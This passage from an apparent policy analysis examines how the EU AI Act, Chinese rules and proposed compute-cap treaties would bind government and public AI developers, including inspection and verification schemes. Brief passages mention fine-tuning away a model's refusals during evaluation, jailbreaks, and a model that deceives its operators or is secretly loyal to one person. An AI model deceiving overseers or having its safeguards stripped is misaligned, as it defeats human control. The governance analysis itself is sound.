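Apertus shows how the lighter duties work for a public developer. The act requires a public summary of the training data, and the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives 14 July as the date version 1.5 entered the EU market, ten days before the official launch. The Swiss developers thus accept that the act applies to them, although they have not signed the EU's voluntary code of practice.

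It is less clear who the provider is. The summary names the Swiss National AI Institute, which Coles and colleagues describe as a partnership between AI centres at ETH Zurich and EPFL. AIAL's *Apertus* (2026), an outside evaluation of the first version's summary, lists the Swiss AI Initiative instead. The term "other body" in the definition may be broad enough to cover either, but a fine would probably have to go to the two universities, which can own property and appear in court.

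The summary contains no compute figure because the official form does not require one. Providers must record compute in a separate technical file kept for the authorities, but the act exempts open-source models from this requirement unless they pose systemic risk. Apertus probably qualifies, since the Commission tolerates narrow safety restrictions in an open licence and those in the Swiss usage policy appear to be of that kind. The same exemption would explain why the developers named no representative in the Union, which foreign providers otherwise need. The Swiss team published its compute total voluntarily, but another public institute could release an open model of the same size without disclosing its total, so the Commission might have to estimate whether the model was near the threshold.

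The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act since August 2026. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A university has no turnover in the commercial sense, so the limit for ETH Zurich would probably be €15 million. The act lets each member state decide how far its public authorities can be fined for breaking other parts of the law, but has no similar provision for the Commission's fines on model providers.

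### The research and defence exclusions

The act does not apply to AI systems or models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also generally does not cover research and testing before a model reaches the market. A public institute could therefore train a model with 5×10²⁵ operations on Jupiter and keep it for its own scientists without becoming subject to the act's duties for model providers.

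Research is not the "sole" purpose of a general-purpose model if its developers also offer it to ministries and companies. CSCS promotes Apertus for research, education, public administration and industry. Officials in the canton of Ticino use it to translate sensitive documents, and journalists in Basel use it to search parliamentary records.

The defence exclusion, by contrast, refers to AI "systems" but not to models. It covers systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a company. A system here is a working product, such as a program for analysing satellite images, while a general-purpose model is a component that could go into many products.

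A European defence ministry that trained a model for its own analysts would probably owe no duties as a model provider, because it would not have placed the model on the market. The finished military system would fall under the exclusion, and the act separately preserves member states' responsibility for national security. If the ministry built its system on Apertus, that system would also be excluded, but the Swiss universities would keep their duties for the public model. A company that sold the same general-purpose model to an army and a bank could not use the exclusion to avoid its duties.

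Internal civilian use is a harder case. Under a recital, a developer's own model counts as placed on the market when the developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, unless the model is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a service for others and do not affect people's rights. A labour ministry that used its own model to decide benefit claims would probably become a provider even if it never released the weights.

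### What changes when the weights are public

The Commission's guidelines treat uploading a model to a public repository as one way to place it on the market, so a research institute that had been outside the act could become a provider on the day it posted the weights. The institute might object that publishing research is not commercial, since the act defines making a model available as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", even if free of charge. That argument is plausible for a model that accompanies a single scientific paper, but much weaker for one with regular updates, customer support and a stated aim of serving industry.

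Publishing a model's weights also limits what a regulator can do afterwards. The Commission could tell ETH Zurich and EPFL to withdraw Apertus, but anyone who had already downloaded the weights would still have them. The universities face the same limit when they remove personal data, because they can only advise users to download fresh weights every six months.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that further training can undo any safety measure built into an open model. They did not try to make Apertus resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its safety training), because they hold that whoever offers it to users must add safeguards. Public AI, a separate group, is one such provider, and it put Apertus 1.5 on its own service on launch day, according to its *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026).

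Others can also build on models that a public institute has already trained. *Jais 3* (2026) describes a family of Arabic models that were built from the finished K2-Horizon models and have average Arabic scores 9 to 35 points higher. Under the EU guidelines' one-third rule, someone who adapts the 375-billion-parameter flagship would become a provider only after training it on more than 5 trillion further tokens. The draft treaty would prohibit a training run on the same model beyond about 0.7 trillion tokens.

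### China's rules for research institutes

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures that took effect in August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They expressly exclude companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. Because the measures also contain no compute threshold, Peng Cheng Laboratory could train a model of any size for its own scientists without coming under them.

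A state-backed institute loses this exemption once it offers a public service, including through an API. It must then meet content and data rules, some of which apply to training it has already done. The service also needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing if it could influence public opinion. In August 2023, regulators cleared the first group of models for public use, which included the Shanghai AI Laboratory's model and products from private companies. It is unclear whether posting weights for download is itself a service, but a company that runs the downloaded model for the public would be providing one.

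Separate ethics rules from 2023 apply even to institutes that never offer a service. Universities, research institutes and companies that do ethically sensitive work on AI must set up a review committee, which must approve a project before it starts. For certain projects, including developing models that can mobilise public opinion, a second group of experts must also review the plan. This is closer to a licence for training than anything in the AI Act, but the trigger is the purpose of the research, so a small chatbot might need the second review when a very large training run for weather forecasting would not.

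### How legal form changes the result

A university is usually the easiest public developer to cover. ETH Zurich and EPFL, for example, can sign contracts, receive a regulator's order and publish what they have done. A law that binds "legal persons" covers them, though one with a broad academic exemption might not. Because they are independent, a minister who wanted to stop a training run might have to use the budget or control of the computer.

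China Telecom is a state-owned company, so the ordinary wording of a rule for companies would cover it. An exemption for "government" should not apply to it unless the drafters include state-controlled businesses. If they did, the exemption would cover China Telecom's TeleChat2, which has the second-highest estimated compute in the table, after Apertus 1.5.

TII is harder to classify, for the same reason as the contractor at Los Alamos. Its parent council has its own legal personality but is attached to the emirate's cabinet, so a court applying a statute that mentioned only "persons" and "government" could treat TII as either a separate developer or an arm of the state. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, avoids some of this uncertainty because its definition of an AI business includes state bodies. But its compute-based safety duties begin at 10²⁶ operations, far more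 than any Korean model in the table used.

Private firms can also train models on public machines. The French company Mistral used Leonardo, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Italy, for its first model in 2023. A developer-based rule would have treated that run like any other by a private firm. Under a cluster-based rule, an exemption for government-owned computers could leave such a run uncovered, and the same applies to a company that buys time on Lux.

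Governments can also control these firms by attaching conditions to the money and chips they provide. South Korea's science ministry began its contest with five teams and eliminated two in January 2026, without needing a law that regulated their models. It could likewise put a compute limit in the grant agreement, and a team that broke the limit would lose its support. However, a firm as large as SK Telecom could still pay for the training run itself.

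## How proposed treaties bind states' own training

A treaty capping AI training would bind the governments that sign it, which would then have to pass laws to extend the cap to companies. The cap would therefore be legally easier to apply to El Capitan, a US government supercomputer, than to OpenAI's campus in Texas. Domestic AI laws, by contrast, start with private developers and leave courts to decide whether the government has the same duties.

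A treaty also removes two arguments that a laboratory could use under domestic law. Triad and the Energy Department could not avoid the cap by each calling the other the developer, because international law holds a state responsible for its own departments and for private firms that act on its instructions. The United States also could not excuse a breach by pointing out that its statute bound only "persons", because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars states from using domestic law to justify breaking a treaty. The United States never ratified that convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

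Researchers and campaigners, not diplomats, wrote the existing draft treaties. The most detailed is a November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, who acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

### Duties on each party

Under Article IV of that draft, each party "agrees to not conduct training runs above these thresholds", which are 10²⁴ operations for a new model and 10²³ for further training of an existing one. It also agrees not to permit such runs by anyone within its jurisdiction. The first promise covers ministries, armies and national laboratories without naming them, while the second covers companies, universities and foreign agencies that rent chips in the country. If an American intelligence agency trained a model above the threshold in a European data centre, the United States would break the first promise and the host country would break the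 second.

A party must report any run above 10²² operations before it starts, including runs it conducts itself. The report contains the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total compute. The coalition's technical body can ask for saved copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. These rules would apply even to a model as small as AuroraGPT.

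Parties would also have 120 days to move every cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100s, which includes every supercomputer, into a declared, monitored site. Each government would give the technical body a register of the chips, with their locations and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. The NNSA would therefore have to list the chips in classified machines such as Venado. Governments would also need approval to move chips and supervision to destroy broken ones.

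Some of the draft's duties apply even to laboratories that don't train large models. Each party promises not to conduct banned research, which could include work on much more efficient training methods or better AI chips. The online version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, restricts any improvement in the efficiency of AI development that comes from better methods for creating frontier models. Those methods include ways of splitting a model among many chips, which Oak Ridge's researchers studied on Frontier. The paper restricts such work only if it would bring large gains.

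The draft treats any unauthorised run above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. Such a run for a materials-science model at Los Alamos could therefore give other parties grounds for "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes as a last resort. The parties also promise not to treat proportionate protective actions as aggression. This threat is more credible against a small state than against the United States or China, both of which have nuclear weapons.

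### Inspectors at a weapons laboratory

El Capitan would come under continuous monitoring. Possible methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and declarations of what the machine is running. Inspectors could also check a declaration by having the job run again, which for one of El Capitan's weapons simulations would require the weapons code. Under the online version, the rerun would take place at the international agency's own facility. The paper only has the technical body coordinate the rerun, so it could take place at Livermore. If no method gave enough assurance, the operators would have to switch off the AI hardware.

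Scher and colleagues expect armies and intelligence agencies to object to any monitoring. They propose lighter monitoring, with more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and tighter security during visits. The government would still have to show that no forbidden training was happening at the site. They concede that other countries might consider this unfair.

The technical body could also restrict the precision of a machine's arithmetic. If it limited El Capitan to 64-bit operations, most simulations could continue, but the machine's peak speed for AI training would fall about sixteenfold.

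Despite the lighter monitoring, an American and a Chinese inspector must still both be on site and approve in writing any run above 10²² operations. The technical body's staff must also have supervised access to the data. The draft provides for access logs and protection against copying, and its notes mention classified data. But showing nuclear weapons data to a Chinese official would still be a crime under current American law, so Los Alamos would probably keep its classified training below 10²² operations.

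### Exceptions and vetoes

Both versions allow exceptions for runs above 10²⁴ operations. These can cover safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else that the head of the technical body considers safe. The versions differ on who controls the decision.

| | Paper | Online version |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | The United States and China at first | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
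| Exceptions above the cap | The technical body authorises them; either council member can veto | Two-thirds of the council must vote in favour |
| Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector | 30 days without a reply counts as approval, unless the agency asks for more time |
| Inspection of a suspected site | Both council members must agree | A majority must agree |
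| Reports of planned runs | The technical body shares them with the United States and China | The agency keeps them confidential unless it finds a violation |

Under the paper's rule, an exception needs no vote, but China and the United States could each veto one for the other's laboratories. Under the online rule, an exception needs ten votes if all 15 members take part. The five permanent members have seats but no veto, so the United States could win an exception over China's objection, or be denied one it considered vital.

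The paper's consensus rule makes exceptions hard to obtain, but it also lets either of the two powers block a surprise inspection of a site on its own territory. A formal finding that one of them had broken the agreement seems to require that country's consent too. The paper compensates by letting both countries use their own intelligence services to verify compliance and by giving them everything the technical body learns. The online version would allow inspectors into a suspected American site even if the United States voted against the inspection, although the inspected country would still have to approve the members of the team.

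### "Civilian or military"

An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), explicitly covers military AI, so it would be hard to argue that it was meant only for companies. It would have each state prohibit the "civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10²⁴ operations. A separate paragraph bans human-level AI and superintelligence for both civilian and military purposes.

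Miotti's treaty would ban the possession and use of models above the cap, so a government would have to stop using any such model, including one it had bought from a company. Switzerland's public administrations would have to give up the larger Apertus model. This ban goes further than anything in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which lets people keep running existing models. Regulation under Miotti's treaty would begin at 10²¹ operations, a tenth of the level at which Scher and colleagues require approval. GenSLMs, the gene models from Argonne, would be above Miotti's threshold.

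Miotti left most of the enforcement for later. States would report the amounts and locations of their own large concentrations of hardware, and the procedure would have to allow for the discovery of "undeclared or secret facilities". But the text only commits states to negotiate in good faith over independent inspectors and an international agency to enforce the ban. It defines an operation as 32-bit arithmetic and gives no rule for converting operations on the shorter numbers that developers now use. The ban would therefore clearly apply to a weapons laboratory, but the system for checking its compliance would be vague.

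### An exempt consortium

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a companion policy paper, adds an exemption that the treaty text does not contain. It recommends that nobody train above 10²⁴ operations except a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the world's only project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI. Scientists from all signatory countries would work there on controlling powerful systems, in closed facilities that have an isolated network and require security clearances.

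The exemption from the cap would cover only the consortium, MAGIC, and not its member governments. Livermore could not use it to train a national weapons model, although the United States could presumably offer a machine to the consortium. Companies could train below the cap, but above a lower threshold they would first have to convince a regulator that the model was safe. MAGIC, the only body allowed to exceed the cap, would also set, revise and enforce it.

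Under the treaty text, the planned international agency would study very powerful AI and could lift the cap once it had compelling evidence of safety. Until then, its host country would have to prohibit large training runs at the agency, as it would anywhere else. Governments that wanted both the treaty and MAGIC would have to write an exemption for MAGIC into the treaty, because MAGIC's security standards alone would not create one.

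Belfield's proposal adds an International AI Agency to back the allied public-private partnership. The agency would certify each country's domestic rules, and countries without certification could not import advanced chips. This penalty would restrain a country that depends on imports more than one whose own companies design the chips. The proposal would, in effect, give the allied governments the privileged position that Miotti reserves for a body open to every signatory.

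### Governments that other proposals imply

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent "anyone" from developing superintelligence for 20 years. It also calls for institutions that can withstand "rogue development by state and non-state actors". Its aim therefore covers government programmes, although "rogue" might allow a state project that other countries had approved.

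*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes global limits on the compute used to train AI models and to run them (inference). Because the limits are global, they imply that governments must observe them too. The inference limit would cover government machines that never train models, such as Minerva and Tara at Argonne. The Keep the Future Human website also describes "attested training", in which the hardware produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of compute used. If a weapons laboratory could prove only the amount of compute and keep the rest secret, it could show compliance without opening its files to a foreign inspector.

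*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of earlier proposals, suggests a treaty that would require rigorous oversight of AI development above a compute threshold. A government could accept oversight more easily than a cap, but the oversight would work only if the overseers had access to the government's classified work.

| Proposal | Government training | Military training | Deciding words |
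|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, both versions | Named | Implied, with lighter monitoring | Each party agrees "to not conduct" large runs |
| Miotti, treaty | Named | Named | "civilian or military" |
| Miotti, policy paper | Implied | Implied | Nobody except MAGIC |
| *A Narrow Path* | Implied | Implied | "anyone"; "state and non-state actors" |
| Aguirre | Implied | Implied | "global limits" |

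None of these proposals exempts a national government or its armed forces from the cap. The main concern behind them is losing control of the AI itself, a danger that does not depend on who owns the computer.

### From signature to domestic law

Signing a treaty would not by itself give an American regulator power over Los Alamos. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators voting to approve a treaty, and even an approved treaty may have no direct effect in American courts. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice did not bind Texas courts, although the United States had a treaty duty to comply with it. Congress had passed no law to give the judgment domestic effect.

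For federal agencies, the president could fill much of this gap without Congress by ordering them not to train above the cap. The Energy Department could then apply the order to its laboratories through their contracts. Companies are harder to bind without a statute. Miotti suggests that a president could begin by ordering a national cap before any treaty exists. Such an order would have a firmer legal basis for government supercomputers such as El Capitan than for companies such as OpenAI, but the next president could revoke it.

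A statute would last longer, but it would have to name the agencies. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 and the related Commerce Department regulations as a precedent for controlling private industry. But the regulations treat the government differently. They do not apply to Defense and Energy department facilities, even those that contractors operate, and other agencies can opt out. These sites remain subject to the convention, but their own departments are responsible for compliance. The act also lets the president refuse an international inspection that may threaten national security, a power the convention does not provide.

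An AI statute that copied this arrangement would leave the Energy Department checking its own laboratories. A clause modelled on the hazardous waste waiver would work better because it would bind agencies and contractors directly. But Congress would have to limit the president's power to grant exemptions, because the draft by Scher and colleagues allows no training run above the cap without international authorisation.

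Congress would also have to reconcile American secrecy laws with the draft's rules on whistleblowers. The draft protects public officials and contractors who report a forbidden training run to the coalition, voids any contract term that would silence them, and has other countries offer them asylum.

### Accepting inspection but excluding military sites

The United States has already accepted international inspections that excluded its weapons programme. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. Some of those countries, including West Germany and Japan, feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. In 1967, during the treaty negotiations, President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American sites to inspection as well. The resulting agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which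 conducts the inspections, took effect in 1980.

The agreement covers nuclear material throughout the United States, except at facilities associated with activities of "direct national security significance". The American government decides which facilities are exempt, gives the IAEA a list of the others, and can take a facility off the list. The IAEA chooses which listed sites to inspect and has chosen only a few. An additional protocol, in force since 2009, gives the IAEA wider access but keeps the national security exclusion.

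The exclusion can cover only part of a site. In the 1990s, the United States let the IAEA inspect surplus weapons material at Hanford and at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, while other work at Y-12 stayed closed to inspectors. A similar AI agreement could open Doudna and Lux, which do unclassified science, to inspection and exclude El Capitan, Venado and the classified cloud regions. The government could also end inspections of a machine by moving it to classified work. Venado would have become exempt this way in 2025, when Los Alamos moved it to a classified network.

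This arrangement suited the nuclear treaty because the inspections were meant to ensure fairness between civilian industries. Everyone knew that the United States had nuclear weapons, so nobody expected the inspections to show otherwise. Inspections under a compute cap would have to show that no government is training a forbidden model anywhere, so excluding even one machine as fast as El Capitan could defeat the cap. The lighter monitoring that Scher and colleagues offer is therefore a better model for a cap than the nuclear exclusion, though military agencies would find it harder to accept.

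Even if a treaty has no exclusions, checking for secret government sites remains an unsolved problem. Scher and colleagues concede that their measures might not expose a state that deliberately hid its chips.

### Compliance and withdrawal

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, concludes that if the great powers could not switch off each other's chips, material penalties would matter little and countries would comply with a cap mainly to avoid damaging their reputations. Reputation offers weak protection against a classified training run, because a violation does no reputational damage until someone discovers it.

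A state could also withdraw openly. Scher and colleagues would allow this if extraordinary events threatened the state's supreme interests, as several arms treaties do, but would require 12 months' notice. During that year the state would have to hand over its large clusters, which for the United States would include El Capitan, or make them permanently inoperable. A government that believed its supreme interests were at risk would be unlikely to comply.

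Finke recommends four months' notice instead, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Four months is about the fastest any frontier data centre has been built so far. But a government that already owned a machine like Solstice could start a large training run as soon as the notice expired.

Scher and colleagues mention a stronger safeguard that they left out of their draft. Switches inside each large cluster would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips. At Livermore, China could use them to disable a computer on which the American nuclear arsenal depends.

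## Arguments for and against exempting government training

None of the draft treaties exempts national governments from the cap. But many policy researchers think governments should build the most advanced AI themselves or share in building it. If companies were under a cap, a government that followed this advice would need an exemption.

### Defence

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, make a military case for a national project. They interviewed more than 100 specialists and expect superintelligence to give whoever builds it first a decisive, possibly permanent advantage. A government that capped its own training would then be trusting its rivals to do the same. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, claims that Communist Party members would make sure China did not obey any limits, while the United States would more or less obey them because its courts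 enforce treaties.

Smaller countries worry instead about depending on foreign suppliers. Abecassis and colleagues want them to build models jointly because a foreign supplier can cut off access, and even free models can carry restrictions. The licence for Meta's Llama, for example, forbids most military uses. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic within months because it had other American suppliers, but a smaller country might have no alternative.

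An army may need strong models without needing models above the cap. If every country observes the same limit, the army's rivals are limited too, so the defence argument for an exemption holds only if some country cheats or refuses to join. An exempt programme would protect against that, but every government could justify an exemption the same way. The cap would then bind only companies, while armies raced each other. NIPP's complaint is a reason to reject a treaty altogether rather than to exempt government training from it.

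### Testing company models

Governments also want to test the models that companies build. Belfield expects independent testers to need structured access to a model and perhaps its weights, neither of which requires them to train anything. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Ordinary testing therefore needs no exemption from a training cap, but it might need an exemption from Aguirre's proposed limit on inference or Miotti's proposed ban on possessing models above the cap.

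Some tests involve a little training. A company may have trained its model to refuse questions about pathogens, and an evaluator may fine-tune the refusals away to find out what the model can answer. For a model with 400 billion active parameters, fine-tuning on 100 million tokens takes about 2.4×10²⁰ operations. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows about 400 times as much for further training. An evaluator who used long rounds of reinforcement learning to match a hostile state's best effort might exceed that limit. *A Narrow Path* could affect even the small test, because its licence requirement depends on whether a modification increases a model's abilities, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

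A government would have to train a model above the cap to learn what one could do before a rival built it, but the cap is meant to prevent such training. Under a strict cap, there would also be no new company models above the limit to test. The argument that governments need an exemption to evaluate models makes more sense under a licensing system, where companies build models above the limit and officials decide whether the companies may release them.

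### Guards and clearances

Weapons laboratories have armed guards, isolated networks and cleared staff. Belfield noted in September 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Harris and Harris think Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, though much of their evidence comes from anonymous interviews.

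In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio calls for secure research at non-profit laboratories that governments do not directly control. The laboratories would develop defences against rogue AI as a "plan B" in case regulation fails. Bengio told an American advisory committee that governments would provide most of the money and that the laboratories would share classified results only with each other. An exemption for government-owned computers might not cover these laboratories.

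Guards help prevent theft, but they do much less about a model that deceives its operators. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. Harris and Harris accept that superintelligence may be uncontrollable. They also warn that a national project built with existing parts could contain Chinese components designed for spying or sabotage, and call for a new data centre with security built in from the start. Their case therefore gives little support to exempting El Capitan as it is.

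### Science without permits

Scientists could object that a permit system would slow harmless work, and even Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea". This objection is strong against their own draft, which covers even AuroraGPT, but weak against a cap of 10²⁶ operations, which no known scientific model comes near.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends leaving small-scale computing and non-AI chips out of most controls. This approach would protect science better than an exemption based on ownership. If Congress exempted government machines, a chemist using the Doudna supercomputer at Berkeley could train models freely, while one doing the same research on a rented cluster would still need permission. Scher and colleagues offer exceptions for safe, specialised uses, which also depend on the type of work rather than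 who owns the machine.

### One project or several

Supporters of a single project think competition makes developers careless. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose that the one exempt consortium start with models about as capable as existing ones, try to make them provably safe, and stop if it fails. The consortium could wait because no competitor would be about to overtake it. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that concentrating safety research in one place could slow it down, since several groups would try more approaches.

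Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines a narrower version of the idea, in which the Western projects merge into one. A merger would probably reduce racing between companies, but China might respond by speeding up or trying harder to steal the model. Companies would also lose some good incentives, such as the incentive to expose each other's safety failures. The paper tentatively concludes that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but stresses how uncertain this is.

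Even if the argument for a single project is right, it supports exempting only one body, since exempting each government would bring back several projects. Belfield's allied partnership could also lead to several projects, because he wants to include American allies but expects agreements with adversaries only later.

### What an exemption would do to a cap

Opponents of an exemption argue that the cap exists because a large enough training run may produce something dangerous, whoever the developer is. They conclude that if runs just above the limit are safe, companies should be allowed to do them too, and if they are not, government laboratories should not do them either. Supporters can reply that a government laboratory with no customers has less reason to release a model early and may protect the weights better. Those differences would address concerns about theft and misuse, but not about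 losing control of the model during training.

An exempt government would also gain power over its own citizens. Forethought points out that if only one project has the best models, few outsiders have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. Someone inside the project could train the model to be secretly loyal to them, which would make a coup easier. The campaign group PauseAI considers superintelligence too powerful for any single company or country. Scher and colleagues think leaving superintelligence to a company would be no better, since perhaps one to ten people would control it. Harris and Harris want even a publicly owned system to have checks like those on the use of nuclear weapons, so that no single person or group could use it alone.

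Foreign governments would have little reason to trust a cap that exempted state computers. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, even without an exemption. With an exemption, an inspector who found an unfamiliar cluster at a military base could not treat it as evidence of cheating, because the cluster would be legal. Barnett thinks states may refuse to let anyone track the chips in their military data centres, but notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START nuclear treaties despite deep distrust. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by letting members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever used this right, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026).

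Companies could take advantage of an exemption too. A developer that had reached the cap could win a government contract, train a larger model at an exempt site and then sell access to it. A contract could require the weights to stay with the government, but the company's engineers would still leave knowing how to train such a model. A strict exemption would have to name the training run and forbid commercial use of the result. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers the opposite risk, that states will use nominally civilian chips for forbidden military work.

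### Four designs in between

Under the first design, governments and companies would have the same limit, but governments would report their training through a confidential channel, which fits the cleared office described earlier. For rival states, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes special verification hardware inside data centres and a jointly verified facility that could process sensitive records without revealing them. In principle, China could use the facility to confirm that a run at Livermore stayed under the cap without seeing the weapons data. According to the report, such a scheme is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. The design protects secrets, but it would still prevent an army from training a model above the cap.

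A higher limit with outside approval would leave room for military training. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty under which member countries could train above 10²⁷ operations only if an international body agreed and they accepted checks that the model was not gaining a meaningful ability to automate AI research. At 40 percent utilisation, El Capitan would need nearly two years to reach that limit and Solstice about four months, so most public laboratories could train without approval for now.

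The approval may also be less independent than it looks. The United States could apparently approve its own training runs, because it would hold 52 percent of the votes and approving a member's run is not among the "major decisions" that need two-thirds. It could also block enforcement against itself, which does need two-thirds.

A third option is a temporary exemption disclosed to the legislature. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* supports the related idea that the first AGI project should run under an explicitly interim arrangement. The draft clause adapted from pollution law would create a temporary exemption of this kind, and Congress could respond by holding closed hearings or cutting funding. Foreign governments, however, would learn nothing about a classified run. A model also remains after permission to train it has ended, whereas pollution has to stop when its exemption expires.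 Barnett calls proving that someone has deleted every copy of a model an unsolved problem.

The last design attaches the rule to chips, so the same limit applies whether a company, a contractor or a ministry uses them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that could prove how much compute went into a model, or that a given set of chips had never trained one above the threshold. Applying the same limit everywhere removes the incentive to move work to a government site, and with such proof a rival would not have to rely on the owner's word. But the design requires chips fitted with these devices. Barnett says the technology still has to advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states, and a government that wanted to cheat would have physical access to the chips.

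The table compares how far each design meets the objections.

| Design | Defence needs a stronger model | The danger is the same whoever trains | Nobody checks the state | Rivals will not believe the cap | Companies move work by contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same limit, confidential channel | Not met | Met | Partly, through cleared officials | Only if rivals can use the channel | Met |
| Higher limit, outside approval | Partly | Partly, above the higher limit | Depends on the votes | Partly | Not met if companies have a lower limit |
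| Temporary exemption, disclosed to legislature | Met | Not met | Partly | Not met | Only if it names the run and bars commercial use |
| Rule attached to chips | Not met | Met | Partly | Met for known chips with trusted devices | Met |

Under any design, letting an army have a model above the cap contradicts the view that the model is too dangerous to build. The confidential channel and the chip rule could work together, since the channel protects secret information and the chip rule supplies figures that do not depend on the government's honesty.

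### Facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about how likely secret state projects are. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret government AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but that governments might build them as they came to understand what AI could do. Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI data to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, but they cannot rule out a hidden site with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days, and one with 100,000 could perform 10²⁶ in the same time.

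Electricity use makes the biggest sites hard to hide. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that a secret run of 10²⁷ operations over two years would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts. Satellites can readily find sites above about 10 megawatts, and only around fifty American industrial sites use enough power to disguise a load of that size. But Parshall's method relies on grid data and excludes off-grid power. A government hiding its own project could generate power on a military base or withhold the grid data.

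The people involved might be harder to hide than the chips. Barnett thinks other countries might notice if leading researchers disappeared into a secret programme, because so few people can advance frontier AI. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as a counterexample, since its purpose stayed secret during the war even though it employed 130,000 people at its peak. Scher suggests paying whistleblowers, as the American financial regulator does through a programme that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

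There is even less evidence on whether public laboratories are safer than companies. The weapons laboratories have decades of experience with dangerous material, but their record includes serious failures. In 2012 three peace activists cut through the fences at Y-12 and reached the building that stores its enriched uranium. In 2014 a drum of waste that Los Alamos had packed with the wrong absorbent burst in an underground repository, which then stopped accepting waste for almost three years. AI companies have had security failures too, but nobody seems to have compared the two records systematically. Accidents with nuclear material also reveal little about how well a laboratory would control an AI model.

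The two sides might also disagree about whether compute is a good measure of military danger. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) hypothesizes that compute predicts specific risks better for military AI than for AI in general, and calls for countries to monitor the compute that goes into military systems. If the hypothesis is right, exempting armed forces would remove the cap from the systems whose risks compute predicts best.
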